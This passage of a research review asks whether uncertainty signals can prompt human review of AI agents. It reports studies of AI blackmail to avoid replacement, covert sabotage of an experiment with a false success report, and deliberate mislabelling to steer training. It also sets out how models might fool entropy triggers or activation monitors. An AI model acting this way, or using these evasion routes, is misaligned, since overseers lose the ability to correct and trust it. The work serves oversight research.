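False alarms were also common. A judge model rejected 700 of the 1,841 warnings about long stretches of similar steps, which are often a legitimate part of debugging. Unnecessary warnings can do harm. In a pilot study, an agent without help found that a testing program was missing and installed it. An agent that received generic reminders after each failure first tried to write code that didn't need the program, and installed it only after several more failures. The researchers noticed that agents often stopped repeating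 themselves unprompted, so ToolPulse waits for a third identical call before it reacts.

### Showing people where the model was uncertain

If a person does the checking, the simplest use of token probabilities is to highlight the uncertain words. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers, who each corrected three pieces of faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. One piece had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens with the lowest probability, and one on the tokens that programmers were most likely to change. To find those tokens, the researchers recorded the edits that nine other programmers made when correcting the same code.

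| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens didn't help on any measure. People worked faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted, but the differences in tests passed could be chance. One example shows why the low-probability highlights didn't help. The model had many reasonable names for a function, so the name was highlighted even though it was fine, while the actual error was a 1 that should have been −1. A trigger that fires on a choice between "free" and "save" has the same problem, but here the false alarm wastes a person's attention.

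The comparison favored the edit-based highlights because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A practical tool would have to predict edits on new code, perhaps from records of programmers' past edits. Codex is also long out of date. But the study supports the general point that a reviewer needs to know where a correction is likely, and that token probability is a weak guide to this.

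Uncertainty highlights can even make people trust a model more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. Some saw uncertainty for each word, some for each step of the argument, some for the whole answer, and some saw none. Word-level highlights made people agree with the model more often. Step-level uncertainty made them search the web and open the supplied links less. None of the displays reliably made their answers more accurate.

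*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring passages of text, suggests a possible reason: a reader who sees a few highlighted passages may assume the rest has been checked. That assumption is most dangerous with self-consistent errors, because methods that compare samples give them the lowest uncertainty scores. The medical experiment didn't test this explanation. Its displays also differed in more than their level of detail, since the word scores came from token probabilities and the others from the model's own statements of confidence.

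Giving people more help with the decision itself may work better. Mei, Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a display that ranks the uncertain items in a text and gives background and a choice of responses for each. In a study of 18 people, participants checked text more efficiently and with less effort using this display than with confidence cues alone. The study was small and run by the system's designers, but the result fits Correa and de Matos's finding that listing the alternatives improved models' revisions.

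### How often agents stop to ask

Agents can also ask a person for help without an external trigger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

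Claude rarely stopped because of doubt over a dangerous action. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request passwords or access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction that Claude hadn't asked for.

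*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable picture, based on almost 18,000 sessions with several coding agents, mostly Claude Code. The agents rarely stopped to ask. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. The two studies are compatible, because an agent can ask more often than people interrupt and still ask rarely. The sessions come from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, so other users may behave differently. Even so, much of the correction happens after the agent has finished its turn, which is too late if the turn included an irreversible command.

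People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Claude Code required approval for every action by default at the time, so some users may have changed the setting just because they disliked it.

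### What an interruption costs

A person reviewing an agent's command spends most of the time finding out what the agent has been doing. Suppose it takes one minute to read the command and nine to understand the situation. The review then takes ten times as long as reading alone, so by the cost rule, an error has to be ten times as likely before the review is worthwhile. Meanwhile, the agent is waiting and the reviewer's other work is unfinished.

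Combining questions can save the reviewer time. Five separate interruptions would take 50 minutes, but five questions at one stopping point would take 14, because the reviewer has to learn the situation only once. Developers seem to prefer this. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system for adjusting how much freedom a coding agent has, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

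A question can wait for a milestone only if the agent can undo the step or work on something else in the meantime. This is usually possible. Among almost a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though this was Claude's judgement. An overseer could therefore interrupt immediately only for irreversible steps and save the other warnings for later.

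Frequent warnings also lead to alarm fatigue, in which people stop taking warnings seriously after many false alarms. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on. In the earlier example, the trigger flagged 40 harmful actions. At the testers' refusal rates, reviewers would stop about seven of those when fresh and two when tired. The experiment didn't involve an uncertainty trigger, and people may pay more attention to a rare warning than to a routine prompt. But reviewers who miss that many harmful actions can cancel out any improvement in the signal.

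Interrupting developers less often can make it harder for them to follow the work. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) points out that developers can judge whether to step in only if they understand the project well enough. Someone who hears from the agent once a day, instead of approving every step, may not know why it is deleting a folder. Twelve of the 21 developers in the *Hedwig* survey were already worried about losing their understanding of their own code. *Vibe-GUIDE* also cites research in which people found an agent's code hard to review and often relied on whether it passed its tests.

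A warning therefore has to include the missing context. If the server agent's run pauses with only the message "high entropy at the command", the reviewer has to work out what is happening without help. A better warning would name the folder, show that the agent never looked for a backup, list archiving as the alternative, and state that the deletion is permanent. The software should take these facts from the server and the agent's command log rather than from the agent's summary. If the agent has mistaken the records for temporary files, its summary will probably repeat the mistake, and the reviewer will have no reason to refuse.

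## Whether deliberate misconduct shows up as indecision

In the examples so far, the server agent deleted records by mistake. Suppose instead that it has read the backup log, can tell that the folder holds the only copy, and deletes it anyway to serve an aim that nobody at the company gave it. An uncertainty trigger can catch this only if the agent's probabilities are spread at some point before the deletion. There are arguments for and against expecting that spread, and much of the evidence comes from models told or trained to lie.

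### Reasons to expect hesitation, and reasons not to

Training for good conduct makes a model more likely to refuse, ask or report honestly. If a goal or a threat also makes a harmful action more likely, the model's probability may be split between the two kinds of action. Lying might spread the probabilities further. A model has to represent the truth to keep a false story consistent, and the true answer may keep some probability when the model writes the false one. For example, if no backup exists, a model lying about it might assign a probability of 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no" when asked whether there is one.

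This only works if the opposing influences are about equally strong. Suppose "archive" and "delete" start with the same raw score, safety training adds s to "archive", and the agent's aim adds g to "delete". At a temperature of 1,

P(delete) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − g))

When s and g are equal, the entropy is 1 bit. When g is larger by 3, "delete" has a probability of 0.95 and the entropy is 0.28 bits. The entropy depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 10 and 13 give the same entropy as scores of 0 and 3. A model could therefore contain a strong conflict that can't be detected from its output probabilities.

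A model that misbehaves deliberately may not hesitate, because once its reasoning or training has settled its aim, it has nothing left to decide. A scheming model could also be selective. Suppose it sabotages a job exactly when it finds no sign of monitoring, which happens on half of all jobs. The entropy of its decision to sabotage is then 1 bit across all jobs but zero on any particular job.

So an overseer would need to know whether safety training has much influence in that situation, and whether any conflict is still unresolved when the model writes the decisive tokens.

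### The blackmail tests of 2025

In 2025, Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main test, each model's goal was to promote American interests. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with one that had opposing goals, and that he was having an affair. No instruction mentioned blackmail, but the emails implied that honest appeals had failed and that nobody else could step in.

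The action entropy in the table is the usual entropy formula applied to two outcomes, blackmail or no blackmail, over 100 runs.

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail | Action entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 0.24 bits |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0.72 bits |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 1.00 bits |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0.61 bits |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0.44 bits |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0 bits |

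A trigger set at 0.5 bits would flag GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o, but not Claude Opus 4, which blackmailed most often. Entropy is also the same for a model that blackmails in 96 of 100 runs as for one that does so in 4, so an overseer can't use it to tell which one blackmails more often.

The figures also limit how often Claude Opus 4 could have been close to undecided. Suppose a share f of its runs reached a point where blackmail and restraint were equally likely. Half of those runs would have ended without blackmail, and only 4% of all runs did, so f can't exceed 8%. Of the runs that ended in blackmail, at most one in 24 passed through such a point. With 100 runs, the true blackmail rate could be from about 90% to 98%, but even at 90%, no more than a fifth of runs could have reached such a point. Claude Opus 3 was near an even split from the start, so its runs did contain indecision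 that a trigger could detect.

When a model lists several options before acting, the list doesn't show that the model was at all likely to choose the others, though a person might take it for hesitation. Anthropic prompted the models to deliberate, and in a demonstration Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options with their pros and cons, including doing nothing and politely asking to talk, before it chose the threat. Models often acknowledged the ethical constraints and then went ahead, which could also look like hesitation.

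Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the high rates in the Claude 4 family in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all safety training at the time consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that in the email scenario, the model fell back on patterns from its original training text and continued the prompt like a dramatic story about an AI. If they are right, these tests are poor evidence on whether good training produces hesitation, because the training hardly applied to the situation.

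Their later experiments suggest that partly effective safety training may produce the most undecided models. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's principles cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, but action entropy fell much less, from 0.93 to 0.70 bits. A model whose rate falls from 96% to zero has to pass through an even split, where entropy is highest. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the evaluation.

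### Where the decision to blackmail forms

*Thought Branches* resampled the blackmail scenario with four open reasoning models, including a version of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that had ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. They then used KL divergence to compare the outcomes when the sentence's idea was present with those when it was absent from the rest of the reasoning.

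Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 is roughly the difference between blackmailing 80% of the time and 77.5% of the time. These statements were also the easiest to remove, since the idea stopped coming back after one to four rounds of resampling. The researchers suggest that they are closer to justifications after the fact than to causes.

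Sentences that set out a plan, such as a proposal to email the executive and threaten to expose him, affected the outcome more than statements that the model wanted to survive. A reviewer would therefore do better to look for the plan, which comes before the email is written. But the study measured changes in outcomes, not token entropy, so it doesn't show that an entropy trigger would have fired at the plan.

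The researchers also tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other runs barely changed the blackmail rate. Resampling the model at the insertion point and keeping one of its own sentences with the intended meaning worked better, cutting blackmail by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence.

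This is some evidence that the outcome was still open midway through these runs. If the model could only have produced blackmail plans, there would have been no sentence of doubt to select. But resampling helps only if something chooses between the versions.

### Newer models in 2026

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for similar failures in newer models. An auditing model simulated the workplace and its staff, and another model classified each run. In one scenario, the acting model had objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the project lead had overruled the objection.

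In the main example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote zeros over the file that controlled the experiment. The training run then finished normally without making the intended change, and Gemini reported success. In its reasoning, it had noted that cancelling the job would alert the team and then written, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly." It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked detailed questions.

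Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly and 8 times openly. Its action entropy depends on what the overseer counts as an action. If the only options are interfering and not interfering, the entropy is 0.29 bits, because the model was nearly certain to interfere. If covert and open interference count separately, it is 1.22 bits, because the model was almost evenly split over whether to hide what it did. A trigger might therefore have had more uncertainty to detect at the step where Gemini wrote its report than at the step where it changed the file.

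Part of this variety may come from the auditing model, which wrote different messages in each run. Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate. Eleven other models interfered covertly only once in a combined 220 runs, although many of these models interfered openly.

Of these cases, this one is the closest to scheming, because Gemini acted on its own objection and concealed it from the people in charge. But Lynch and colleagues report outcomes and written reasoning, not token probabilities, so we can't tell from this case what an entropy trigger would have measured. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

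Recognising a test can make a model look more settled than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario, but when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation, it blackmailed in about 7% of runs, which raised its action entropy from zero to 0.37 bits.

Another scenario tested compliance with a dishonest user. The founder of a failing company asked the model to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in 20 of 20 runs (an action entropy of zero) and GPT-5.5 in 13 of 20 (0.93 bits). In some runs GPT-5.5 refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in others it warned them without telling the founder. Tampering with the records is harmful, but it isn't scheming against the founder, because he requested it.

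The clearest written signs of conflict came from Claude models that graded whether other models had followed their operators' instructions. In every transcript, the graded model had refused on ethical grounds, so the right label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. It gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when the prompt said instead that "compliant" labels would serve as the negative examples.

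Claude Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered the consequences for training and returned "compliant". In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it was "genuinely uncertain" which label was honest and considered declining, which the prompt allowed, but also returned the wrong label. So a model can express doubt while knowingly misbehaving. However, as with the server agent that had already called the files temporary, the model may have settled on the label in its reasoning before writing it. The 90 calls in each condition also covered 18 different transcripts, so a rate between 0% and 100% could mean that a model was certain about each transcript but decided differently across them.

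### What models report when they deceive

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities and also asked models about their own answers. After answering, a model rates two things on ten-step scales. The first is reported belief, the probability that its answer is true, and the second is commitment, how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged.

The main tests ran Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash on three benchmarks. They used 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each from ThoughtCrime, 300 scenarios from DeceptionBench that pressure the model to mislead someone, and 334 items from MASK about known facts and disinformation.

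Each item came with one of five instructions. Two asked for an answer, one neutral and one persuasive, without requesting anything false. The other three asked for a false answer that was stated plainly, made to seem honest, or given with maximum certainty. GPT-5-Nano then read the reasoning and the answer, but not the confidence reports, and flagged attempts to mislead someone. It agreed fairly well with human annotators (F1 of 0.92 for deceptive answers) but less well with some other models, one of which matched its verdict only 70% of the time.

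Models that lied on instruction usually reported the lie when asked. For example, GPT-OSS wrote a blog post claiming that birds are surveillance drones, then gave its commitment as 0.65 and its belief as 0.05. Across the three models and benchmarks, average belief in deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 when the instruction asked for something false. Commitment was higher and easier to change. Qwen's average commitment on ThoughtCrime was 0.44 for lies that had to seem honest and 0.85 for lies that had to sound certain, while its belief stayed below 0.08.

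In blinded comparisons of two deceptive answers to the same prompt, annotators said in 78% of cases that they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment score. The answers could also differ in other ways, so the score itself may not be the reason.

Token entropy had no consistent relationship to lying. The table shows how average entropy over the whole response changed, in nats, compared with the neutral instruction on the same items.

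| Model and instruction | ThoughtCrime | DeceptionBench | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain falsehood | −0.135 | −0.452 | +0.125 |
| Qwen, honest-seeming falsehood | −0.055 | −0.003 | +0.037 |
| GPT-OSS, plain falsehood | +0.155 | +0.146 | +0.098 |
| GPT-OSS, honest-seeming falsehood | +0.226 | +0.140 | +0.094 |
| GLM, plain falsehood | +0.042 | −0.008 | +0.004 |
| GLM, honest-seeming falsehood | +0.073 | +0.006 | +0.024 |

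On ThoughtCrime, a plain falsehood lowered Qwen's entropy by about 12% and raised GPT-OSS's by about 20%. These figures are the most reliable. The plain-falsehood results for both models on the other two benchmarks don't match Asad and colleagues' own summary of comparable runs, which suggests that those results came from runs with different settings. Excluding those results removes the most extreme figure, −0.452, but the two models' entropy still moves in opposite directions on ThoughtCrime.

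An average over hundreds of tokens can also hide a change in uncertainty at the lie itself. On ThoughtCrime, the tokens of Qwen's final answer had an average probability of 0.97 under the neutral instruction, 0.85 for plain falsehoods and 0.79 for honest-seeming ones. Qwen's uncertainty therefore rose at the false answer, even though its entropy over the whole response fell. GPT-OSS and GLM showed almost no change at the answer. The software couldn't always locate the final answer, so these figures exclude up to a quarter of Qwen's responses and more of GLM's.

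### Detecting deception that the instruction didn't request

Some models also misled people when the instruction didn't ask for a falsehood. With the neutral instruction on DeceptionBench, the monitor flagged 47% of Qwen's answers, 57% of GLM's and 11% of GPT-OSS's. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for separating flagged from unflagged answers under the neutral and persuasive instructions.

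| Signal | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK | GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | GPT-OSS, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reported belief | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Low commitment | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Low average token probability | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.75 | – |

For Qwen and GLM, asking whether the answer was true worked better than reading the token probabilities. Reading the probabilities worked better for GPT-OSS on DeceptionBench, though there were only about 30 flagged answers.

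Staying in role doesn't fully explain the low belief. When Qwen and GLM were shown their neutral-condition answers again in a fresh context, they assigned an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56 to the flagged answers and 0.77 to 0.81 to the others. But flagged and unflagged answers mostly belong to different questions, so some of the AUROC may come from the type of question, as with the probes that detected hard tasks.

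Low belief is also hard to interpret when the answer is advice. In one scenario, Qwen had to introduce a counterfeit luxury item so that customers would think it was real. It suggested describing the item's look without naming a brand, rated its commitment at 0.75 and labelled the answer "almost certainly incorrect". A marketing suggestion is hardly true or false, so "incorrect" may have meant improper. That would still be useful to an overseer, but it isn't a belief about a fact.

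This scenario also shows that "unrequested" deception can be very different from scheming. The researchers' instruction was neutral, but the scenario asked the model to fool customers. The model complied, then gave its answer a low score when the researchers asked. A scheming model would be trying to mislead the researchers, so it would have a reason to misreport its belief to them too.

Asad and colleagues also tested models with backdoors, which had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's first name. Of twelve combinations of model and trigger, six worked well enough to analyse. In Qwen2.5-72B with the name trigger, all three signals were close to chance at separating false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 for low belief, 0.50 for low commitment and 0.45 for low token probability. Average belief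 was 0.87 for false answers and 0.89 for correct ones.

In the other five combinations, token probability had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98 and often did better than the model's own reports. So training can make false answers as confident as true ones, but here their token probabilities usually still differed somewhat. The reasoning mostly treated the false answers as correct, so these cases are closer to errors built in by training than to deliberate lies.

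### Studies in which unsafe answers had higher entropy

The best support for expecting hesitation comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful answers with refusals by four small Llama and Qwen models across 1,000 jailbreak attempts. The harmful answers had higher average token entropy in all four models, with the largest gap in Llama-3.1-8B (1.16 against 0.48) and the smallest in Qwen2.5-7B (1.02 against 0.65). If the scores were normally distributed, these gaps, relative to the spread of the scores, would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.66 to 0.76.

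Shen and colleagues explain the gap as a conflict between well-practised refusals and unfamiliar harmful text. Phrases that signalled willingness to help had higher entropy than phrases that named a risk, which fits that account. But refusals also tend to repeat stock sentences, so we would expect them to have low entropy anyway. The study also compares harmful answers with refusals rather than with ordinary helpful answers of similar length, and a long set of harmless instructions might have much the same entropy as a long set of harmful ones.

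They then trained the models to prefer their own lowest-entropy answers, without safety labels. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of resisting jailbreaks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%. This confirms that the most predictable answers were mostly refusals, but the result is consistent with either explanation of why they were.

A model's entropy can also rise without any conflict, because its safety training has worn away. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, studied a Qwen coding model that further training on insecure code had made broadly misaligned. After the words "I wish I could", the model with intact safety training put most of its probability on a few harmless continuations, such as "help". The misaligned model and the original model, before any safety training, both spread their probability over more words, including "erase". Giordani concludes that the misaligned model had returned to its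 earlier behaviour rather than gained a new aim.

Both studies suggest that an entropy trigger could detect some failures of safety training. But a jailbroken model is complying with a user, and the eroded model has lost a restraint. Neither has to hide a plan from its overseers, so neither result shows how uncertain a scheming model would be.

### Signs of conflict inside the model

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) looked for the conflict in the model's activations instead of its output. In the first experiment, GPT-2 models learned to answer questions falsely when the prompt contained a trigger and correctly otherwise. A separate model, the "naive liar", learned only the false answers. If the two kinds of model have different activations when they answer falsely, the difference can't be caused by the answer being wrong, because both answers are wrong.

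The measure is called residual rank. It takes the activations for all the tokens in a prompt, finds the independent directions along which they are spread, and calculates how much lies outside the eight largest:

RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + … + σₙ)

The σ values are the sizes of the directions, ordered from largest to smallest. In the smaller GPT-2 model, residual rank was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. Nyoma interprets the higher value for triggered lies as a sign that the model is in conflict with its own knowledge.

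Prompt length is a serious problem for this interpretation. A prompt has at most as many directions as tokens, so residual rank is zero for prompts of eight tokens or fewer and tends to rise as they get longer. In the GPT-2 test, only the lying runs had the extra trigger word. Nyoma later controlled for length on Qwen2.5-1.5B by padding the honest prompts. Lies still scored higher on all 20 facts, although the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. This is a weak control because the padding was the same word repeated, which probably adds few new directions.

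Later tests used Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models without special training. When a role-play prompt told them to give a false answer, residual rank was higher for the lie than for the honest answer on every fact. In Phi-3, it was also higher for lies (0.300) than for honest errors (0.198). But in the smallest Qwen model, uncertainty alone raised residual rank, so the measure can fail to distinguish lying from uncertainty.

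The test closest to strategic deception was a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false and chose its own lie. Residual rank was higher for the lie on all 24 facts that Qwen2.5-7B lied about and all 11 that Phi-3 lied about. But the instructions still told the model to deceive, so a model that hides an aim of its own could behave differently.

Even if the conflict is real, it may not show up in the token probabilities. In the smaller GPT-2 model, Nyoma also tracked which token each upper layer ranked highest, and that token changed more often between layers during triggered lies than during honest answers. A model could switch between candidates in this way and still give its final choice a probability of 0.99. An entropy trigger would then miss the lie, though a probe might catch it.

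Asad and colleagues found less sign of such a conflict while a model is writing. They trained probes to detect deception from the activations of Qwen and GPT-OSS as the models judged finished responses. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 there, but did no better than random directions on activations from when the models wrote the responses. The sabotage probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues also relied on asking the agent a question after each tool call. A model may therefore be able to recognise its own deception when asked, even if that recognition can't be detected while it is deceiving.

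## Whether a model could manage its own apparent uncertainty

A model that deletes records on purpose would benefit from looking certain when it does so. It could also look unsure the rest of the time, so that reviewers have no time left to check the deletion. To do either deliberately, it would need access to its own confidence, influence over the signal the overseer measures, and a reason to use that influence. No known study has shown a model spontaneously faking its token entropy. The existing evidence concerns these conditions separately, and some of it shows that training can make a signal misleading without any intent on the model's part.

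### Access to its own confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer a question. The researchers gave four models 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. At first the models had to answer. The researchers read the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "4" and rescaled them to match how often each model was right.

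GPT-4o then received the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. It declined 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in the first phase predicted which questions it would decline. The effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, topic or how easily a search could find the answer. At a confidence of about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline.

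In the third phase, the researchers changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They measured the difference between its activations on 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to declining and its activations on 25 where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions. It declined 66.5% of these when they pushed hardest towards low confidence, 28.2% without intervention and 7.0% when they pushed hardest towards high confidence.

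The effect is large, but the design may exaggerate it. The two groups of questions differed in how much the model preferred answering to declining, so the added activations may partly encode that preference rather than confidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence. But they count the probability of declining as part of that shift, so their analysis can't fully separate confidence from the preference for answering or declining.

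In the last phase, the researchers prompted the models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. GPT-4o followed this instruction loosely. At 80% confidence, it still declined half the time when the threshold was about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the original instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. A model would need much finer control to stay just below an overseer's threshold.

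In a separate run, the models also rated their answers in words. These ratings correlated only weakly (0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence from the token probabilities, yet each measure helped predict when the models declined to answer. Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted both measures, but they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. This suggests that a model can have access to its confidence but little information about whether its answer is right.

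*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this with a different test, in which altering models' activations while leaving the text unchanged changed what the models reported about their beliefs. Models therefore seem to have some access to their own confidence, although none of these experiments gave them a reason to hide it.

### Influence over what a model says

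A model has the most direct influence over its stated confidence, because it can write different words. In the tests of deception, models told to sound certain could raise their stated commitment to an answer that they rated as almost certainly false.

A model's stated doubt can also differ from its real doubt when nobody has asked it to misstate that doubt. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy with verbal uncertainty, which is how doubtful an answer sounds, as rated by a second model. The table gives the correlation between the two measures on three sets of factual questions, and the share of questions each model declined to answer.

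| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: declined | Llama 3.1 8B: correlation | Mistral 7B: declined | Mistral 7B: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5.4% | 0.59 | 1.9% | 0.46 |
| NQ-Open | 9.1% | 0.38 | 6.1% | 0.24 |
| PopQA | 42.8% | 0.05 | 15.4% | 0.15 |

The correlation is lower where the models declined to answer more often. A model that always writes "I don't know" sounds very doubtful but has a semantic entropy of zero, because all its answers mean the same thing. Refusals may therefore explain part of the mismatch. But Ji and colleagues found many wrong answers that sounded certain even though the model gave different answers when sampled again.

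Researchers traced verbal uncertainty to a single direction in the models' activations. Adding this direction made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound less so. The doubt in a model's wording can therefore be raised or lowered, at least by outside intervention.

The mismatch between a model's verbal uncertainty and its semantic entropy is useful to an overseer. For Llama on PopQA, semantic entropy alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, and adding verbal uncertainty raised it to 0.76. On TriviaQA the gain was only about 0.005. If a model changed only its wording, its semantic entropy would stay the same, and an overseer could detect the change from the gap between the two measures.

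### Influence over token probabilities and repeated samples

Token probabilities are harder for a model to change without changing its behaviour, because the software samples the model's words from them. Suppose the server agent gives "delete" a probability of 0.99. To raise the entropy at that token to 1 bit, it would have to lower the probability to 0.5, and it would then delete the folder only half the time. An agent that is set on deletion already looks certain at the command, so it wouldn't need to fake certainty there.

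The agent could appear unsure in the words outside the command with little effect on what it does. The choice between "free", "save" and "recover" doesn't affect the folder, so the agent could spread its probability over all three and still delete the folder every time.

Some models have had little control over how widely their probabilities spread, even when the task called for a wide spread. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat for the outcomes of chance events. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the models' entropy for a coin flip was at most 0.02 bits, because they almost always gave the same side. For a die roll, GPT-4.1's entropy was less than 0.5 bits, compared with 2.58 for a fair die. The prompts asked for an outcome, not a particular entropy, so this is only indirect evidence about deliberate control. The evidence is also dated, because research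 from 2026 found that frontier models can take an action at a chosen low rate.

Agreement across samples depends on what the model does in separate runs, none of which has access to the others' output. If the agent has a settled story, such as that the last backup ran on Tuesday, it will tell that story in all ten samples and its semantic entropy will be zero. It may have to invent any details the story doesn't cover, and those could differ between runs, so an overseer could ask which program made the backup or how large the file was. But an honest agent that doesn't know these details may also give varying answers, so disagreement would suggest that the agent made up its answers, but not why.

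### Influence over activations

Activations are the furthest removed from a model's written output, and researchers disagree about how much models can control them. Experiments on this question borrow from neurofeedback, in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) reported that models could do something similar. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) objected that the models might have succeeded by superficial means, without any special access to their own activations.

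Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, designed a test to distinguish between these explanations. A model sees a score computed from its activations and has to raise or lower it over many turns. When five models could write any sentences they liked, two moved their own scores considerably, one of them by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But other models could move those scores about as far by writing the sentences for them. The two models could therefore have moved their scores by working out which sentences had the right effect, which doesn't require access to their own activations.

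The researchers then kept the sentence the same, so that a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of ten models showed no control over the score. In the other three, telling the model to raise its score rather than lower it made a difference of at most about 2 points.

They also tested eight models against monitors for deception and five other concepts. None learned to lower a monitor's score, as a model would have to do to avoid detection, but one learned to raise it. These were open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the monitors did not measure uncertainty, so the result is only a rough guide to what a larger model could do to an uncertainty probe.

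Learning from feedback within one conversation seems to have a weaker effect than the other methods Baldelli and colleagues cite. Fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors, and models told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence can make probes miss the concept in most trials.

### A reason to use it

A model has a reason to manage its apparent uncertainty only if it expects the signal to matter. It might know this from published research, or infer it during a run if a reviewer appears each time it hesitates. Knowing the details may not help it much at present. Baldelli and colleagues found that telling models how the software computed the score rarely helped when the sentence was fixed, and made them do worse against the monitors.

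An agent may also have a reason to hide its uncertainty even if it has no hidden aim. If a user tells it to finish overnight without interruptions, for example, it might leave out its doubts about a folder to avoid causing a pause.

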